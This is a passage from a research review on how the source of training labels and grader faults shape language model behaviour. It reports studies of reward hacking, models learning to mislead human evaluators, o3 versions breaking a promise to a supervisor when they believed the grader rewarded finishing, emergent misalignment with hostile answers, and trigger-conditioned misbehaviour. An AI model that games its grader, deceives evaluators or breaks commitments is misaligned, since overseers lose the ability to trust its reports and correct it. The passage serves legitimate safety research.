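The savings also depend on a good measure of confidence. The figures above use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. When the researchers instead asked a reasoning model how confident it was and sent the logic puzzles it was unsure about to people, the total cost was 22 percent higher than using people alone, probably because nearly every puzzle went to a person anyway. Beck (2025) had more success with self-reported uncertainty in *Improving Annotation Quality*, where it reduced the need for experts in labelling satellite images.

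A developer should test any confidence cut-off before using it to decide which labels to accept unchecked. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) examines a model called Jev that gives a confidence score with each label. On a typical task, Jev was at least 90 percent confident about 38 percent of the items, but only about 82 percent of those labels were right.

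Disagreement between two models is another signal, which Yi (2026) used in *Double Triangle Annotation* to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. The system accepted a field if two models read it the same way. Otherwise, a person compared both readings with the page. A second pair of models and a second person repeated the work, and a reviewer settled the remaining conflicts. Agreement between models settled more than 85 percent of 13,595 fields.

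When people see two conflicting readings instead of a single suggestion, they have the advantage of not being able to just approve what is on the screen. The second round also helped on the one page that Yi tested in detail, where the reviewer corrected a doctor's entry that an annotator had accidentally left completely blank. The final text of that page had about three wrong words in a thousand.

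The method relies on two models rarely making the same mistake. That is plausible for a smudged house number, but Kim and colleagues found that models often chose the same wrong answer to exam questions. Yi recommends also sending people a random sample of the fields on which the models agree, which would reveal shared mistakes unless the people make them too.

### What makes a human check worth paying for

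In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much human checking improves a reward model. They collected 40 million public preference pairs. In an early test, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought no improvement. In another, they filtered new pairs in different ways and compared the resulting reward models' average benchmark scores. Filtering by models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Filtering by models did 0.9 points better when their prompts included similar pairs that people had already labelled, so each human judgement could improve many machine judgements.

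The gain from human labels depended heavily on how the annotators worked. When they saw only the conversation and two answers, their labels added 0.4 points. When they also had notes on what a good answer to that request should contain, the labels added 1.1 points. When they also had to follow a strict procedure, which included looking up facts and having a model run any code, the labels added 3.2 points.

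The careful procedure surely takes more time per pair, and the researchers don't report what it cost. Even if it took five times as long, it would still have produced more improvement per hour than the quick look. Annotators could consult chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves, so the chatbots' mistakes could have influenced some labels.

### The five sources side by side

The prices below come from different tasks and years, so only the large differences between them mean much. Most of the prices exclude the cost of checking the data.

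| Source | Cost | Scale | Suitable tasks | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | About $0.17 for a quick label; roughly $1.30 for a preference pair | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of items | Quick judgements that most people can make, such as tone or sentiment | Shared habits, such as trusting a confident answer |
| Experts | An average of $86 an hour advertised by one large supplier; a hard task can take a day or more | Hundreds to thousands of items | Subjects where a mistake is dangerous and laypeople would miss it | Wrong answers to very hard questions; disagreement over borderline cases |
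| Authors and researchers | $0.08 for a label from someone already using a chatbot; £4.20 from a recruited writer; staff time for researchers | About a thousand hand-made examples; far more one-click labels | What a writer felt or meant; categories that the researchers defined | Careless labels that nobody else can check; researchers seeing what they expect |
| Users | Almost nothing to collect, but a lot of filtering | Millions of conversations | Finding out what people really ask and where a model fails them | Rewarding answers that please; silence from people who gave up |
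| Models | From $0.0025 to about $0.36 for a label; $0.01 to $0.02 for a preference pair | Hundreds of billions of tokens | Tasks that a program can check; large amounts of routine labelling | The same mistake repeated throughout the data, often shared by the model that checks it |

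## How faults in the data become faults in the model's behaviour

All five sources produce mistakes. Random mistakes mostly slow training down, but a model learns the pattern when mistakes are systematic. In reinforcement learning, the model can then find and repeat whatever its grader wrongly rewards.

### Why scattered mistakes mostly cancel out

Suppose 95 raters in 100 prefer answer A to answer B, which gives A a lead of about three points in a reward model. A software fault then swaps a random 20 percent of the votes. A now has 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77 of the votes, and its lead shrinks to about 1.2 points, but it still wins. If e is the share of votes swapped, then

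recorded share for A = e + (1 − 2e) × true share.

The better answer stays ahead as long as the error rate e is below 50 percent. But the errors multiply its margin over an even split by 1 − 2e, so the developer needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons to measure it equally well. That is about three times as many at an error rate of 20 percent, 25 times at 40 percent and 100 times at 45 percent.

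In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's choices as correct, corrupted a known share of them, and trained a small model on the result with DPO. When the error rate was below 30 percent, each additional 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat its untrained version more often than not at a 45 percent error rate, but lost to it at 50 percent. The researchers concluded that the rate of error matters more than the type, but they tested only three types, all of them random.

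Reward models are similarly tolerant of faulty labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that they stayed fairly accurate with 30 percent of labels flipped, though their predictions moved closer to 50–50. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered the average score on a standard test from 0.843 to 0.804, and replacing half lowered it to 0.757.

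Real preference data may be noisy enough to affect a model's behaviour. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used an automatic tool that flagged 39 percent of the labels in Anthropic's crowdworker data as possibly wrong. Such a tool can't distinguish a mistake from a sincere minority opinion, so some of the flagged labels are probably not errors.

For graders that only pass or fail an answer, the useful number is

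J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

A grader's J is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, so a grader that accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. According to the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors mainly change how long training takes if J is above zero. The theory predicts that the model learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is below zero.

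*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports mixed results. With the rewards flipped on 40 percent of questions, one model's score on a maths test still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when 30 percent of rewards were flipped, where J is 0.4, so the theory is incomplete.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because it studies wrong answer keys instead of flipped rewards. If the key to a maths problem is a random number, the grader rejects nearly every right answer, so J is close to zero and the model has almost nothing to learn from. The paper also notes that annotation errors in real datasets are often systematic.

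### Damage that an accuracy score doesn't show

Even random errors can do more harm than a developer notices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly flipped labels in Anthropic's data and trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Flipping 10 percent of the labels reduced accuracy at predicting raters' choices by only 0.9 percentage points. But accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much, and the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved with about 16 percent of labels flipped in the small model and 33 percent in the larger one.

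Wu then had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers, and used a reward model trained on the unaltered labels to score the picks. The model trained with half the labels flipped picked answers that were no better than random ones. Yet its own scores for its picks kept rising as it got more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

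Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu reversed the 30 percent of pairs with the clearest difference, the reward models still worked adequately. Reversing the 30 percent that were the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, errors also fell mostly on close calls but did no extra harm, probably because the labels on those pairs were roughly random. Wu reversed every close call, which made the error systematic.

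Asking raters to explain their choices may not catch such errors. Wu had 50 crowdworkers compare answers and give reasons for their choices. In four of each worker's comparisons, the page asking for reasons showed the answer the worker had rejected. Workers did not object in 91 percent of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

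Collecting more data doesn't correct a mistake that raters share. If 60 percent of them prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer 0.4 points higher. Another million comparisons with the same split would only make that estimate more precise.

Fatigue can lead raters to make the same errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the judgments of raters who work under the same conditions may drift in the same direction, and that the reward model will learn this drift. The paper does not measure the effect, but its argument is consistent with how reward models learn.

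Some systematic errors are harmless. If every rater is slightly too strict, all the scores fall together and the comparisons between them stay the same. *Beyond Binary Preferences* tested a systematic shift in the ratings, and the average score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846. Systematic errors are dangerous when they are tied to something the model can learn to do.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program computed the right answers, so the researchers could make the grader err in a chosen way and still measure the model's true accuracy. The percentages below come from Gupta and Joshi's summary.

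| Fault in the grader | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6 percent of sums right |
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | The model drops the format and then catches up |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Accuracy rises, then stalls |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at 64.3 percent |
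| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6 percent |

A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum, but it stops learning once nearly every answer earns the reward. With "python", the model not only added the word but also began writing something like a computer program and making up its output. In one case it gave about −33 for the sum above, whose correct answer is about 80.

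The grader's error rate at the start of training predicted the result poorly. A trigger word can be rare in the model's early answers, so the grader looks nearly perfect until the model learns to use the word every time. The trigger's reliability also mattered, since the model didn't exploit a fault that worked only half the time.

Models used as judges have faults of this kind. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge tended to approve answers that began as if reasoning would follow. By the end, 94 percent of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

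### What a rater's approval buys

Few raters would approve an empty answer, so the more worrying case is a careful rater who misses only convincing errors. On a set of very hard questions, 5 percent of a model's answers might be right, 5 percent wrong but convincing, and 90 percent plainly wrong. The rater would accept the first two groups and reject the third.

Suppose that, before training, 5 of every 100 answers a model gives are right, 5 are wrong but look right to the rater, and 90 are plainly wrong. The rater approves the first two groups and rejects the third, so 95 of the 100 judgments are correct. Reinforcement learning then makes approved answers more likely. Because both approved groups earn the same reward, they grow at the same rate until the plainly wrong answers have gone. The rater now approves every answer, but only half of them are right.

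Training has helped, since the model used to be right only 5 percent of the time. But the rater can't see any of the remaining mistakes, so the share of answers the rater judges correctly has fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent, even though the rater hasn't changed.

Small changes to the rater lead to very different models:

- If the rater also rejects one right answer in ten because it looks odd, convincing wrong answers earn slightly more on average. With enough training they take over completely.
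- If an expert catches a random half of the convincing wrong answers, right answers earn twice as much as those do, and in the long run the right answers win.
- If the expert always catches wrong doses but never misquoted studies, and each makes up half of the convincing errors, the model keeps misquoting studies. It ends up right two thirds of the time, with full approval.

Both experts miss half of the convincing errors at the start. They differ only in whether the misses follow a pattern.

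### Wen and colleagues' experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks, with rewards meant to stand in for human approval. One task was to answer a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The other was to write a program. For the story task, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

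People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per story question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
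| Stories, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0 percent | 65.1 percent |
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7 percent | 70.2 percent |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6 percent | 47.9 percent |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more correct than before. The evaluators were still making an effort, as they used their full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than they had before the training. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote. When the researchers rewarded a model for correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

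Later work has considerably weakened the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the story. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can learn little except how to sound convincing.

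Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, with no sign that the model was fooling the reward model. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The cuts therefore explain the lack of improvement in accuracy better than they explain the deception. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

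Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, arguing that cutting long inputs is common and that hiding the story imitates busy raters who can't check a long document. This fairly describes some rating work, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention the cuts.

The programming result has held up better. The code also cut about a third of the programming prompts, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The result is still based on ten students. The critics also accept the general danger, which OpenAI had encountered when it trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

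### Learning what the grader wants

Besides picking up habits that happen to be rewarded, a model could learn to predict what its grader rewards and aim for that. Such a model is hard to recognise, because whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, it behaves exactly like a model with the intended goals.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour followed:

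1. A model wrote thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the tested model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task, with no mention of either preference, and compared what they did.

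The documents described only what each side wanted, never how a model behaved, so the copies had no conduct to imitate.

The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
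|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent |

The late version was very honest or very dishonest depending on what it thought would score well. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership or an invented EU law. Its choices changed much less when the conflict was between two of those others, so it hadn't just become more obedient to everyone.

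Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests showed the same tendency. On one measure, the grader's influence on gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after such training, while its influence on Kimi K2.5 rose only from 2 to 15.

This matters for every source of grades, because a model can learn to meet a pharmacist's rubric, get a user's thumbs-up or pass a program's tests instead of doing the task. A more accurate grader leaves fewer cases where the two goals differ. Where they agree, pursuing either one earns full marks, so the grades can't be used to determine which one the model is following.

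The study doesn't compare sources, so it can't show whether human or machine grades make the problem worse. The evidence of growth comes from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and not from the version of o3 that OpenAI released. Planting false beliefs may also have had side effects. Both sets of documents made the early version of the model break its promise much less often, perhaps by drawing its attention to honesty.

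### From insecure code to bad conduct

A pattern in the data can also affect a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would wish for or what to do when bored. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were malicious or hostile to people. Some recommended dangerous activities, and others said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The fine-tuned model gave them less often on a broader set of questions.

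The controls narrow down the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect, so fine-tuning alone did not cause it. Models trained to go along with harmful requests behaved differently from the insecure-code model, so that model had not simply lost the habit of refusing. In the most telling control, users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the bad conduct almost disappeared. The model seems to have generalised from the deception implied by the original examples. A reviewer who checked only the code would have found the two datasets equally faulty.

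The researchers also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. It misbehaved in other conversations only when the marker was there, so a test without the marker would have missed the problem.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), a later paper from OpenAI, offers an explanation. It reports a pattern of activity inside the model that is associated with villainous characters. Strengthening this pattern produced bad conduct, and weakening it reduced bad conduct. On this account, the fine-tuning strengthens a kind of character the model had already learned in pretraining. Training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the effect.

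The faulty examples don't have to be deliberate. Højmark and colleagues cite research at Anthropic in which a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks also behaved worse in other situations. Weak tests could therefore affect more than a model's programming. One remedy is to tell the model during training that the cheating is allowed, which resembles the security class control. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial fix and cite a 2026 study which found that common fixes can leave the bad behaviour in place but hidden until a cue triggers it.

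### When the test has the same blind spot

Suppose a developer tests the model from the approval example, which answers correctly half the time and gives convincing wrong answers the other half. Its score depends almost entirely on who marks the answers.

| Who marks the test | Answers marked right |
|---|---|
| The rater who supplied the training grades | 100 percent |
| A new rater with the same blind spot | 100 percent |
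| A new rater who catches half of the convincing errors | 75 percent |
| A correct answer key | 50 percent |

Keeping the test questions secret doesn't help, since the fault is in the marking. The model may score even better than its training data would suggest, because training has removed the mistakes the rater can see.

A similar problem arises when one model writes the training data, grades it and tests the result. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models together provide about as much information as two independent votes. They also describe a judge that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one. A judge that passed its checks on an older model may therefore miss most of the errors in a newer, stronger one. Schroeder and colleagues showed that human labels don't solve the problem if the labellers saw the model's suggestions.

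Independent evidence is easiest to get from other annotators. They help most when they have more time than the first group or know something it didn't, as a pharmacist would when checking drug advice. Asking the question in a second format can also reveal doubts that didn't show up in the first. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students scored answers singly and also compared them directly, and the items that seriously divided them were mostly different in the two formats. The overlap was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

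Automatic checks don't depend on how an answer sounds, but they have faults of their own. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four set-ups of common maths checkers accepted between 54 and 95 percent of correct answers written in a different form. In another, for 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from a well-known coding benchmark, an attacker found a program that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. An automatic check is most useful when the model has never trained against it. In a study that trained a model on tests that wrong answers could pass, the training reward looked 8.4 points better, but accuracy on separate, stricter tests hardly changed.

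Real-world outcomes are harder to fake. A customer either has a restaurant booking or doesn't, whatever the chatbot told them. But outcomes come late and have many causes. A patient may recover despite bad advice, and nobody may ever learn whether a condolence letter helped.

Unlike the other tests, unfamiliar situations can show whether a model's good behaviour depends on the conditions of its training. Anthropic's models trained against blackmail scored better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar ones, as did models trained on some crowdworkers' questions. Højmark and colleagues' method also changes what the model believes about its grader, though they warn that future models may notice the planted belief and hide their reaction.

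### Why not judge the model by tests alone?

The source of training data may seem irrelevant. Users deal only with a model's behaviour, so if two models behave the same in every situation, it makes no difference that one learned from professors and the other from a chatbot. The source also predicts behaviour poorly. Nearly half the items in Self-Instruct were faulty, yet training on the dataset still greatly improved GPT-3. Egashira and colleagues couldn't predict the damage from a grader's initial error rate, even though they had created the faults themselves. On this view, a developer should spend its money on better tests and not worry about who wrote the data.

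The argument would hold if a test covered every situation, but no test does. A developer checks a few thousand situations and assumes that the rest are similar. For the late version of o3, that assumption could have been badly wrong. A developer who tested it only while it believed that honesty earned the reward would have seen it keep its promise 91 percent of the time. The developer could not have learned from that score that the same model would break its promise 87 percent of the time under a different belief.

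Højmark and colleagues discovered this with a test, as supporters of testing can point out, but they chose that test because they knew an automatic grader had scored the model throughout its training. Records of the data can likewise show developers which more ordinary faults to test for. If a developer knows that crowdworkers graded its model's medical answers, it can have pharmacists look for advice that is confident and wrong. If it knows that GPT-4o both wrote and graded the answers, it can choose a judge that isn't related to GPT-4o. Without those records, it might still run the same tests, but only by luck.
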